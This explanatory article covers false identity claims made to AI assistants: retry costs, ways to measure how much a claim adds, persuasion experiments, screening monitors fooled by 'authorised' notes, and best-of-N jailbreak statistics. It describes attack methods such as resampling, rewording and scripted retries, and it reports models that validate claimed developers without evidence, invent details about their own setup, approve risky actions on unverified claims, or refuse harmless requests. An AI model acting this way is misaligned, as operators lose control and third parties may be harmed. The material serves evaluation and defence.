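# Repeated false identity claims to AI assistants: success rates, costs and defences

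## Why a false claim costs less to retry with an AI assistant than with a clerk

A pretext is a false story someone tells about their identity or authority to get help that the listener would otherwise refuse. Fraudsters use pretexts on bank staff, drug seekers use them on pharmacists, and some users now try them on AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. With an assistant, a pretext is a kind of jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help its rules forbid. Anthropic, which makes Claude, accepts in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its public account of how the model should behave, that Claude typically cannot verify who it is speaking with, and that people sometimes use claims about themselves to jailbreak it. A pharmacist often can't verify much either, so the bigger difference is how easily someone can try again after a refusal.

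Suppose a man falsely tells a pharmacist that he is a nurse and asks for dosing details reserved for clinical staff. If the pharmacist doesn't believe him, he has lost half an hour and a bus fare, the pharmacist has seen his face, and trying another pharmacy means another trip. If an AI assistant refuses him at home, he can paste the same story into a new conversation.

| What a failed lie costs | With a pharmacist or bank clerk | With an AI assistant |
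|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes to hours, sometimes an appointment | Seconds, or almost none if a script does the typing |
| Travel | A trip to each new counter | None |
| Being recognised | The clerk may remember the face, the voice and the story | A new conversation starts without the old one, though the provider may still recognise the account |
| A note on file | Other branches, and sometimes other firms, can see it | Logs, usually with that one provider |
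| Prosecution | A real risk where the lie is for drugs or money | Remote for the lie alone, since someone must first notice it and tie the account to a person |

The note on file can last longer than anything else in the middle column. *DRN-3250133*, a decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms, describes a Mr C who applied for a mortgage in June 2018. The lender suspected fraud, turned him down and recorded him with Cifas, a fraud-prevention organisation. In August he applied again through a different broker and learned that the application could not proceed. In December 2020 he admitted to the lender that his documents were false and asked it to remove the entry. Most UK banks and credit providers belong to Cifas, which can keep an entry for up to six years.

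The Ombudsman explained in another decision, *DRN-3645749*, that a firm needs evidence good enough to take to the police before it files an entry. A clerk's hunch doesn't meet that standard, so many failed lies to humans leave no lasting record. Lying to a pharmacist can also be a crime under Title 21 of the U.S. Code, where obtaining a controlled drug by misrepresentation or deception carries up to four years in prison, or up to eight for someone with a relevant earlier drug conviction.

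### How an assistant produces an answer

An assistant is a language model that people use through a chat window. The model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software nearly always takes the most likely token. Many current models write out some reasoning before the reply, and chance affects that reasoning too.

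The model can therefore refuse a borderline request on one attempt and help with it on another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it refuses a certain message 97% of the time and helps the other 3%. Someone who sends that message a hundred times should expect about three helpful replies, even though the sender and the story stay the same.

An earlier message can influence a model's reply only if it is in the text the model receives. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Conversation state*, describes each request as "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, the developer's program resends the earlier messages with the new one, or has OpenAI's servers attach them, and the model processes the whole transcript again. A new conversation starts without that transcript, so an earlier refusal has no effect on the next answer. Some products have a memory feature that carries notes between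 conversations, but a new account starts without them.

Providers also run many copies of the same model at once, all with the same weights, the numbers that fix a model's behaviour. A liar who visits six pharmacists is looking for a lenient one, but the same text in the same setting has the same odds with every copy of a model. A script can try several copies at the same moment, and a wording that works on one works equally well on the rest until the provider changes something.

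Anthropic's constitution for Claude recommends imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message, because so many people write to Claude that its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". It also says some tasks are dangerous enough that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to do harm. Retries complicate the 1,000-user exercise because it treats each message as coming from a different person. If one man uses a script to send fifty of the thousand messages, he needs only one useful answer, so the share of bad senders understates the chance that a bad sender gets help.

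### Resampling and rewording

The man with the nurse story can retry in two ways. He can resample, which means sending exactly the same text again and hoping for a different answer. This works only because the model's answers are partly random. Each attempt in a new conversation has the same chance of success as long as the model and its settings stay the same. At temperature zero, where the randomness is turned down to nothing, the same refusal comes back nearly every time. He can also reword the request or claim, which changes the probabilities themselves, for better or worse. Rewording can work even at temperature zero, but it takes some effort, or a second program to write the variants.

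When someone retries in the same conversation, the first refusal and the first version of the story are still in the text that the model processes. If the man said he was a nurse two messages ago and now says he is a doctor, that text contains the contradiction. Starting a new conversation removes it. Repeating the same claim to the same pharmacist is almost useless, and changing the story is counterproductive because the pharmacist remembers the old one.

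### Doctor shopping

People do retry against other people on a large scale. In doctor shopping, for example, a patient gets prescriptions for the same drug from several doctors who do not know about one another. McDonald and Carlson (2013), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Opioid Diversion by “Doctor Shoppers” in the United States*, analysed 146.1 million opioid prescriptions that US pharmacies filled in 2008. If all 19 million patients had come from one population with chance variation, about 19,000 would have seen more than five prescribers in ten months. The real figure was 359,000. The data fitted well only when McDonald and Carlson allowed for three populations, of which the most extreme, 0.7% of buyers, averaged 32 prescriptions from 10 prescribers.

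McDonald and Carlson had no data on diagnoses, and they caution that they could classify very few of these patients with certainty as diverting drugs. Some were probably ill people with badly coordinated care. Doctor shopping seems far more common among people dependent on prescription drugs. *Co-prescription network reveals social dynamics of opioid doctor shopping* (2019) cites an estimate of nearly 40%. Shoppers present false symptoms and occasionally forged scan reports, so each prescription comes with a diagnosis that looks legitimate, and the pattern is visible only when someone compares the visits. People who monitor AI assistants face a similar detection problem.

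American states built databases, called prescription drug monitoring programs, that record the controlled drugs pharmacies dispense, so that a doctor can look up a patient's history before prescribing. Buchmueller and Carey (2017), in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*, used claims from 2007 to 2013 in Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for elderly and disabled people. They compared how opioid use changed in states that adopted a program with how it changed elsewhere, and they separated the ten states that required doctors to check the database from those that only allowed it.

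Databases that doctors did not have to check had no detectable effect. Few doctors used them. A year after Florida set one up, fewer than one in ten physicians had created a login. Where the law required a check, the share of enrollees with prescriptions from five or more prescribers fell by 8%, and the share using five or more pharmacies fell by more than 15%. The share with four or more "new patient" visits in six months, a fairly direct measure of retrying, fell by 15%. Use of statins and antidepressants, which few people visit several doctors to get, did not change, which makes it more plausible that the checks caused the drop.

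These effects are real but modest, and Buchmueller and Carey also found some leakage. Residents of states with mandatory checks began to get more of their opioids from prescribers in other states, whose records their own doctors mostly could not see. Opioid poisonings showed no statistically significant fall. The voluntary databases are a worrying precedent for anyone who runs an assistant, because a log that nobody checks when the next request arrives has much the same weakness. People can also take a false claim to another provider's assistant, just as patients went to prescribers in neighbouring states.

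### Cheap pseudonyms

Doctor shoppers' prescriptions can be linked by their legal name, but online a person may be able to change names freely. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who joined an internet support group with an invented eating disorder. When the members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then to another group. After a different hoax in a group for parents of premature babies, members began checking that newcomers really were such parents, and some newcomers disliked the suspicion.

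Friedman and Resnick modelled this as a game. In every round, players meet in random pairs and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheats get nothing. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves permanently and newcomers replace them. If names are permanent, one simple rule can keep everyone honest: cooperate with everyone except players who broke the rule in the last round. Cheating then gains a player 1 in the current round (2 instead of 1) but loses 2 in the next (−1 instead of 1) if the player is still in the game, which has probability 1 − α. Honesty pays as long as 2(1 − α) is at least 1, which means that no more than half the players leave each round.

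This stops working when name changes are free, because a cheat can return as a newcomer, receive everyone's cooperation and avoid the loss of 2. Treating newcomers badly until they have "paid their dues" still works, because it makes a new name worth less than an old one with a good record. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with a few malicious players, or even occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves substantially more cooperation than this one. Honest newcomers are therefore treated badly too, because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats.

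The proof does not apply directly to an AI assistant, which is not a player in this kind of game, but the reasoning still holds that a penalty vanishes when a person can start again as a newcomer. In one respect, the assistant's honest users are worse off than the game's honest players. A newcomer in the game eventually becomes a veteran, but a real nurse is a newcomer each time she opens a new conversation, however many honest questions she asked last month. The constitution gives the example of a business that instructs Claude to treat every user as an anonymous member of the public, whatever they claim to be. Under that instruction, a man gains nothing by lying about who he is, but the nurse is also treated as a newcomer however often she returns.

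Friedman and Resnick considered two ways around the problem. The first is an entry fee, which puts a price on each new name. Newcomers can then be worth trusting, but the fee shuts out people who value the service at less than the fee. The second is a certificate that gives each person a single pseudonym per community, which isn't linked to their real name and can't be replaced if they ruin its reputation.

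### When another attempt is worth making

An attacker has reason to keep trying while p × V exceeds c, where p is the success rate per attempt, V is what success is worth to the attacker, and c is the full cost of one attempt. That cost includes risk, calculated as the chance of being caught multiplied by the resulting loss.

In an example with invented figures, the information is worth $500 to the man with the nurse story. A trip to the pharmacy takes an hour of his time, which he values at $20, plus $10 in fares. He also sees a 1% chance of trouble that would cost him $10,000, which adds $100. The cost of an attempt, c, is therefore $130, and the trip is worthwhile only if the pharmacist is at least 26% likely to believe him. With the assistant, an attempt takes half a minute, worth about 17 cents, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a $30 account adds 3 cents. At 20 cents, an attempt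 is worthwhile if its chance of success is better than one in 2,500. The assistant can therefore be the better target even if it is far harder to fool than the pharmacist.

The rule also explains why people tend to give up on clerks. Each failure raises c, because more people are on the lookout, and lowers p, because fewer easy counters remain. With an assistant that does not link attempts, c and p can be the same on the hundredth try as on the first. This is why evaluators learn more from best-of-N tests, in which an attacker makes up to N attempts and keeps the first success, than from a single try. But after a hundred refusals of the same text, a sensible attacker lowers their estimate of p and either rewords the claim or stops.

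Retrying a false claim with an AI assistant carries some risk and can leave identifying records, though such retries are often described as costless and anonymous. Many services require an account, paid plans record payment details, and OpenAI's interface for developers saves responses for 30 days unless the developer turns this off. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* page lists repeated violations of its usage policy among the grounds for a ban. According to its Transparency Hub, the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 for violations of all kinds.

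Some users now have to prove their identity. OpenAI occasionally asks for a government-issued ID. Anthropic has introduced identity checks "for a few use cases", according to a statement TechRadar quoted in April 2026. A contractor called Persona holds the documents and selfies, as Anthropic's *Identity verification* page explains. A ban tied to a passport is close to Friedman and Resnick's single pseudonym, except that the checker learns the user's real name.

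Legal tracing is possible but, on the published figures, rare. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic received 20 government requests for account information other than the content of conversations, and supplied data in 7 of them. It received 2 requests for content and complied with both. For most people who try a false story once or twice, the realistic risk is losing the account. If that is a paid account under their own name with years of work in it, c may well exceed the value of the answer. For someone with many spare accounts, the expense is roughly the price of the next account, spread over the number of attempts it survives.

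## Measuring what a false identity claim buys

The break-even rule p × V > c requires an accurate value for p, which an evaluator can measure by sending a request many times and counting how often the assistant helps. The count alone does not show whether the lie made any difference. Suppose an assistant gives a hospital dosing table to 4% of users who simply ask and to 10% of users who say they are nurses. A liar who claims to be a nurse succeeds 10% of the time, but the claim adds only 6 percentage points. This difference, called the claim increment, helps an operator decide what to fix. If p is high and the increment is near zero, the assistant gives out the table about as often without the claim, so making it more suspicious of nurses would annoy them without making the table harder to get.

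### Running the test

1. Choose requests whose proper answer depends on who asks. Dosing limits for a hospital drug and another person's account records both qualify. The boiling point of water doesn't, because anyone may have it, and neither does a nerve-agent recipe, which no job title should unlock.
2. Write each request with and without the claim, and keep everything else the same. A useful third version contains an irrelevant claim of similar length, for instance that the user is a gardener. It separates the effect of the profession from the effect of adding any personal detail.
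3. Reword both versions several times, since a claim that fails in one form may work in another.
4. Send every version repeatedly, each time in a new conversation, with the settings and instructions that real users get.
5. Grade the answers without knowing which version produced them, and count partial help separately from full help.
6. Subtract the success rate without the claim from the rate with it. Report this increment for each wording as well as the average, and give the number of attempts.

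Measuring a small increment takes many attempts. If 15 of 300 attempts succeed with the claim and 6 of 300 succeed without it, the increment is 3 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.9 points. The true increment could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 6 points.

The average also matters less to an attacker than to an evaluator, because the attacker can use whichever wording works best. The evaluator should look for that wording too, then retest it with fresh attempts, because its high score may just be luck. If twenty wordings each have a true success rate of 2% and are each tried 50 times, there is about a 30% chance that at least one will succeed four or more times, an observed rate of 8% or more.

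Grading errors matter most when successes are rare. If a grading model mislabels one refusal in a hundred as help, an assistant that never helps will appear to have a p of 1%. A person can usually read the few apparent successes and throw out the mistakes.

### What a run of refusals proves

If the assistant refuses every attempt, the measured success rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the assistant refuses all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the highest plausible success rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The result is known as the rule of three: after n attempts without a success, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

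Thirty straight refusals therefore still allow a p of nearly 10%, and 300 still allow 1%. Even 1% is well above the rate at which the man with the nurse story broke even, which was one success in 2,500 attempts. To rule out a rate that high, an evaluator would need about 7,500 straight refusals. A script can easily run that many attempts, but few people would do it by hand.

The attempts also have to vary in both wording and request. Thirty repeats of each of ten wordings give decent evidence about those ten but very little about an eleventh. For estimating what share of all possible wordings would work, the sample size is ten, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26%. Similarly, ten questions about painkillers reveal little about how the assistant handles bank records.

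### Persuasion experiments

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with much the same design. The researchers asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning on) how to make six regulated substances. They tested seven principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, such as authority, liking and scarcity. For each principle, they paired a prompt that used it with a control prompt of similar length, tone and context. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in all.

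Appeals to authority raised compliance from 25% to 35%. With 9,000 conversations in each group, the margin of error from chance is little more than one point. But the prompt in the published example describes a scene in which a famous scientist, rather than a stranger, asks for the recipe, and the user doesn't lie about having a job. Unity, the principle of appealing to a shared identity, raised compliance from 23% to 45%, and its example was similar, with the user's sister in place of the scientist. Both results show that a model's answer can depend on who appears to be asking, but neither directly measures how much a claim such as "I am a nurse" raises compliance.

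Compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% for liking to 57% for social proof, where the text mentioned that university courses discuss the synthesis, even though the models and substances were the same throughout. This 38-point range is nearly four times the authority increment, so an evaluator who chose a control carelessly could greatly overestimate or underestimate the effect of claiming to be a nurse.

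The 25% and 35% rates include partial compliance, where the model named reagents but left out quantities or temperatures, so they overstate how often anyone got a usable recipe. Meincke and colleagues also chose substances for which models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. This is a sensible way to detect an increase, since requests that always fail leave nothing to compare, but the figures do not carry over to requests that models refuse firmly. A language model graded the conversations. According to Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, people checked a random sample of 70, and their scores correlated with the model's at about 0.73.

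The effect looked far larger in *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), in which Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues tested the older GPT-4o mini. They now label the study preliminary. Across all seven principles, compliance rose from 33.4% to 72.1%. For authority alone, the security news site Red Hot Cyber reports that naming a well-known AI developer raised compliance from 32% to 72% for a request to insult the user, and from 5% to 95% for a request to explain how to make lidocaine, an anaesthetic. The requests and prompts changed along with the models, so the fall from a 90-point increase to a 10-point one is not a clean measure of progress.

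Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance drops sharply when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, and that the researchers had to use subtler prompts to get an effect. So a crude false claim may reduce compliance compared with making no claim, while a plausible one still increases it. An evaluator who tests only crude claims will underestimate how much compliance a careful liar can get.

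### Notes that say "authorised"

Many businesses now let AI agents take actions such as exporting data or changing someone's access, and use a second model to approve or refuse them. This monitor, a screening classifier, often receives only a short note about the request. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured how much a claim of authorisation in that note changes the monitor's decision.

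Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be legitimate if someone had really authorised them, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard. Eleven monitors judged each action with each of four notes. The first note made no claim, the second said the action was authorised but marked this as unverified, the third simply said it was authorised, and the fourth said that this was verified. The monitors were nine small open models and two hosted ones, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini. Hu could read the probability of "approve" directly from the open models, which avoids the need for hundreds of repeated runs when the answer is a single word. The hosted models answered each case five times. The table includes six of the eleven monitors to show the range of results, and its last column subtracts the first column of results from the third.

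| Monitor | No claim | Claim marked unverified | Bare claim | Claim marked verified | Claim increment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% | +95.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% | +22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% | +35.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | +8.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% | +59.0 |
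| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% | +22.5 |

The bare claim raised approval for all eleven monitors. Mistral-7B had the smallest increase only because it approved nearly everything without the claim, so a small increase isn't reassuring without knowing the baseline. When the claim was visibly labelled "unverified", four monitors approved less often than with no claim at all, but the other seven still approved more often. Adding the word "verified" to a bare claim had almost no further effect, and in this set-up it was only a word in a note, which an attacker could easily type too.

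Hu then tried requests that other researchers had written. Nine open models approved 15.6% of 754 harmful prompts from WildGuard, a collection for testing safety filters, when there was no claim, and 29.8% with a note that a supervisor had authorised the request. Adding the word "verified" raised approval to 36.5%. On 250 unsafe agent actions from a second benchmark, ATBench, the supervisor note raised approval from 53.0% to 73.5%. These increases of 14 and 20 points are smaller than most of those in the table, probably because Hu's own cases depended entirely on authorisation, while many of the benchmark requests were bad no matter who had approved them.

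The "unverified" label may be lost without an attacker removing it. When Hu passed correctly labelled notes through models that compress text for an agent's memory, the models lost the label's meaning in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. In a complete chain of summariser, memory and monitor, approval of risky actions rose from at most 5% with the label intact to between 57% and 81%. With a better summariser, approval fell but stayed above 40%. Telling the monitors to reject unverified authorisation worked for some models, but others stayed vulnerable or began refusing legitimate requests.

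Chat assistants with a memory feature may have the same weakness. If a man falsely says he is a nurse and the memory stores "user is a nurse", his next conversation begins with the claim recorded as fact. Evaluators should therefore run the test with memory on and off, and leave some time between the claim and the request.

### When the model writes the identity test

Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, studied what happens after a model rejects an identity claim. They told ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 that the user had helped to develop them, and all five rejected the claim. They then asked each model to write questions that would tell a real developer from an ordinary user, gave it answers prepared from public technical information, and asked for a verdict.

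Claude declined to write the test because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT wrote one but concluded that the test could show only knowledge, not identity. Qwen and Mistral wrote questions about things such as private datasets and internal tools, graded the answers with no record to check them against, and declared the user verified. Llama also accepted the user as its developer. It then claimed to see details of its own settings and hosting, some of which did not match the Windows computer it was running on.

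This kind of quiz is worse than no identity check, because it turns a refusal into an acceptance without adding any evidence about who the person is. Anyone can look up good answers or get them from another model. An evaluator who stopped after the first refusal would have passed all five models, so some test conversations should continue past the refusal and ask the assistant to check the claim.

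Accepting the claim did not visibly give the claimant more access. When Abbas and Xu asked Qwen and Mistral whether the verdict changed their safety rules, their tools or what they would disclose, both answered no. A model's description of its own behaviour is weak evidence, though. Sending the same restricted requests before and after the verdict and comparing the success rates would be more convincing. Llama refused requests for server names and passwords after accepting the claim, but it may have had none to disclose.

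Abbas and Xu report one outcome for each model and don't say how many times they repeated the test. If a false claim fails in a single attempt, the exact formula behind the rule of three still allows a success rate of up to 95%. Their study therefore shows that three of the five models can make this mistake, but not how often any of the five would. The study also concerns false claims to be a developer. False claims to be a doctor, lawyer or police officer may well succeed more often, because people in those jobs have ordinary reasons to ask an assistant for help. An operator whose users make those claims has to measure their success rates directly.

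### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Claude should use the 1,000-user exercise in Anthropic's constitution to choose one answer for everyone who might send the same message, weighing the good and harm it would do across the group. Context can still change the answer. The constitution allows Claude more latitude on maximum medication doses when there is good evidence that the user is a doctor, as long as Claude remembers that the user may be posing as one. The business that deploys Claude can also tell it to trust users more.

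OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, relies more on rank. The company revised it on 29 October 2026, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. Root-level instructions, the highest kind, come only from the Spec itself. Below it, developers direct their applications, and users direct the model within the limits that developers set. Someone who claims to work for OpenAI is still a user under this scheme, so believing the claim should not give them any new powers.

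A claimed profession is harder to classify because it is information about the user, not an attempt to give orders. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revised Spec has a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. Someone who mentions being a nurse may reasonably get a more technical explanation. Graders should consider separately whether she should also get information that the model would refuse to others. A more technical answer is a success for the attacker only if it contains the restricted content.

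Neither document is evidence of what a model does. OpenAI's announcement of the new version, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes the Spec as an account of how the company wants its models to behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

When a mistake would be serious, there is a good argument for giving everyone the same answer, whatever job they claim to have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask for the maximum dose of a dangerous drug. A hundred are nurses, five want to poison someone, and the rest are curious or worried. Eighty of the nurses mention their job. If nobody lies, everyone who claims to be a nurse is one. Once people learn that the claim gets them the answer, the five poisoners will make it too, and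 all five will get the dose. Poisoners will then be 5 of the 85 claimants, or almost 6%, compared with 0.5% of everyone who asked, so someone who makes the claim will be more likely to be a poisoner than the average person asking.

The rule does stop people who would not lie, such as someone in distress who asks on impulse and gives up after a refusal. For some requests these people could be the larger group, and then requiring a claim still does some good, even though anyone can fake one. The rule protects much less against someone willing to try several stories.

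### Varying a claim that changes nothing

If no version of the claim changes the success rate, an attacker gains nothing by inventing better ones. Fifty attempts under fifty job titles are then as likely to succeed as fifty copies of the plain request. The attacker can still succeed by resampling, because small chances add up over many attempts. But the operator can concentrate on reducing the success rate per attempt, without worrying about which claimed professions make the model more likely to comply.

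This holds only if the increment is near zero for each wording. An average of zero could hide one wording that adds 10 points and another that subtracts 10, and the attacker would soon learn which to use. At a temperature of zero, resampling is nearly useless, but a new job title may still change the answer to a borderline request, so an operator who lowers the temperature should repeat the test at the new setting.

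### Honest professionals and verified access

If a nurse and a man falsely claiming to be one type the same sentence, the model receives the same text from both, so the claim has the same success rate, p, for both. Lowering p for the liar therefore lowers it equally for the nurse. If the operator wants typed claims to have no effect, some people with a good reason to ask will not get the help they asked for.

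Honest users may suffer more than the attacker does. At a p of 10%, a nurse who asks only once is refused nine times in ten, while an attacker with a script needs about ten attempts on average to succeed. A rate in the middle therefore harms mostly honest users and gives little protection against a persistent liar.

Hu also measured wrongful refusals, using 16 harmless requests that any monitor should approve. Llama-3.1-8B approved 40% of them when the note carried an authorisation claim labelled "unverified", compared with 70% otherwise. In the test of the full chain, Qwen2.5-14B refused all 16 while the label was intact. These monitors had become more cautious about everything and showed little sign of being able to tell risky requests from safe ones. An evaluator can detect this by adding harmless requests to the test, with and without the claim, and reporting how many the assistant refuses.

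Verified access can serve honest professionals without making typed claims useful again. The user proves her role outside the conversation, and the software passes the result to the model in a form she can't edit. Abbas and Xu recommend that the record contain the role, who vouches for it, how strong the proof was and when it expires. Neither the user nor the model should be able to create or upgrade such a record by writing something. They note that standard tools for this already exist, including the digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, and OAuth, a widely used protocol for giving one service limited access to another.

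For the nurse, this could mean signing in through her hospital. The assistant's software would receive a record that the hospital vouches for her as a nurse until her contract ends, and could permit dosing questions on that basis. The man who claimed to be a nurse would now have to steal or borrow a login, which is much harder than typing a sentence. The kind of identity check that Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes require would not be enough, because a passport proves a person's name but not their profession.

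The record has to stay separate from the text until the final decision. If a summariser turns it into the words "verified nurse", the monitor will again be reading something that anyone could have typed. Abbas and Xu therefore want ordinary software, not the model, to decide which sensitive tools a person may use. A developer can check the result by adding a third arm to the claim-increment test, which would then compare the plain request, the request with a typed claim, and the request from an account with a real credential. The typed claim should add nothing and the credential should add a lot.

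Verified access also leaves people out. A hospital can vouch for its own staff, but a retired nurse, a student or a freelance carer may have nobody to vouch for them, and some professionals will not want to attach their name to a sensitive question. Someone with a genuine credential can also misuse the answer or lend the login to a friend. Operators who rely on verification still need to decide how much to tell unverified users, and the best available answer is whatever the operator would be willing to tell any stranger who sent the same message.

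## Estimating success over many attempts

The per-attempt success rate, p, describes a single attempt, but a liar using a script may make hundreds. A more useful figure for an operator is success within N attempts, the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts gets the help. An evaluator can measure this directly when N is small but has to calculate it when N is large. The usual one-line calculation is correct for a single request but can be far off for an average over many requests.

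### One request with a fixed success rate

If one request has the same chance p of succeeding in every new conversation, N attempts in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, as in the rule of three. The attacker gets the help unless all N fail, so:

success within N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1%, a hundred attempts all fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one success. The hundred attempts produce one success on average, but some attackers get two or three and others get none. The chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 69th attempt and 95% at the 299th. If the operator cuts p to 0.1%, the attacker needs 693 attempts for a 50% chance, about ten times as many.

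How much a false identity claim improves the chance of success also depends on the number of attempts, N. Suppose a request succeeds 1% of the time without a false claim to be a nurse and 2% of the time with it. The claim adds 1 percentage point to the chance of success in a single attempt, and about 23 points to the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts (87% against 63%). Over 1,000 attempts it adds almost nothing, because the plain request will nearly always succeed at least once.

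The formula assumes that p stays constant. Someone who learns from each refusal and improves the story will do better than it predicts. Differences between wordings can make an attacker do worse. Suppose half of all wordings of the nurse story work 2% of the time and the other half never work, so that the average is 1%. An attacker who picks one wording at random and resends it 100 times has only a 43% chance of success, because he may have picked one that never works. If he picks a new wording at random each time, his chance is 63%, as the formula predicts. An evaluator who tests one wording repeatedly will therefore, on average, underestimate the chance of success for an attacker who rewords.

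### Requests that differ in difficulty

A test normally covers many requests, and some are much easier to get answered than others. Putting their average success rate into the formula overstates success over more than one attempt whenever the rates differ. Easy requests succeed early, so further attempts on them add nothing to the share of requests answered, while the hard ones keep failing. The table shows three sets of requests that all have a mean p of 1%.

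| Attempts per request | Every request at 1% | A tenth of requests at 10%, the rest at zero | Rates spread as Beta(0.25, 24.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 33% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 61% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 78% |

An evaluator who tries each request once cannot tell these sets apart, yet at 100 attempts one is six times as leaky as another.

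The last column uses a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. Its parameters α and β set its shape, and its mean is α/(α + β), here 0.25/25, or 1%. Few requests in this set have success rates near the mean. About one in twenty succeeds more than 5% of the time, half succeed less than 0.2% of the time, and roughly a quarter succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts.

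*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this distribution to predict the results of large attacks from small tests. One reason for choosing it is that it is easy to update. After k refusals in a row, the expected success rate of the next attempt is α/(α + β + k), which falls as k grows because a run of refusals is evidence that the request is a hard one. In the example, the expected rate falls from 0.25/25, or 1%, to 0.25/125, or 0.2%, after 100 refusals, and to about 0.02% after 1,000.

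The chance that all of the first 100 attempts fail is the product of the failure chances at each step:

(24.75/25) × (25.75/26) × … × (123.75/124) ≈ 0.67

That leaves a success rate of about 33%. An attacker can use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop. The man with the nurse story broke even at one success in 2,500 attempts. If all he knows is that his request comes from this set, his expected success rate falls to that level after 600 refusals.

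### How averaging produces a power law

Each factor in that product has the form 1 − 0.25/(25 + k). For small x, the logarithm of 1 − x is close to −x, so the logarithm of the whole product is about −0.25 times the sum of 1/(25 + k). That sum grows like the logarithm of (25 + N)/25. The share of requests still refused after N attempts is therefore close to:

(25/(25 + N))^0.25

Once N is much larger than 25, the share of requests still refused after N attempts is proportional to N^−0.25. This is a power law, in which multiplying N by a fixed factor always multiplies the share by a corresponding fixed factor. In this example, halving the share takes 16 times as many attempts. By contrast, the chance that a single request is still refused decays exponentially, halving after each fixed number of extra attempts.

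Several research teams had seen power laws in averaged results, although the simple formula gives exponential decay for each request. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how both can hold. They proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of single-attempt success rates p is proportional to p^(b − 1) near zero. There are then enough very hard requests that, however large N becomes, some are only beginning to succeed.

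The exponent therefore depends on the hardest requests in the set, and the mean p is a poor guide to it. An operator who makes the easy requests harder will lower the mean p but may not change how fast success grows at large N.

### A test with up to 10,000 attempts

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports a large test of this kind on the leading models of December 2024. The test used 159 harmful requests, none containing a pretext, from HarmBench, a standard test set. A program tried each request up to 10,000 times at temperature 1, making small random changes to the text before each attempt, and stopped at the first answer that an automated grader marked as harmful. People then reviewed the flagged answers and counted those that gave relevant information, even if incomplete.

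GPT-4o gave harmful help on 89% of the requests within 10,000 attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on 78%. When the researchers sent Claude each plain request once, it helped with one in 159 (0.6%), so a single-attempt test would have made it look almost perfectly safe.

Claude's rate rose from 41% within 100 varied attempts to 68% within 500, which fits a mixture of easy and hard requests. If every request had the same chance p of success on each attempt, a rate of 41% at 100 attempts would imply 93% at 500 and practically 100% at 10,000. Hughes and colleagues also found that the same requests tended to be hard for different models, with rank correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. Much of the difficulty seems to come from the request, so the curve depends on which requests are tested as well as which model.

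Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed these data request by request. The failure rate on each request fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the simple formula predicts, while the average across requests followed a power law for most models. For Llama 3 8B, a small open model, the average fell faster than any power law. The model had complied at least once with every request within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no hard requests left to slow the decline.

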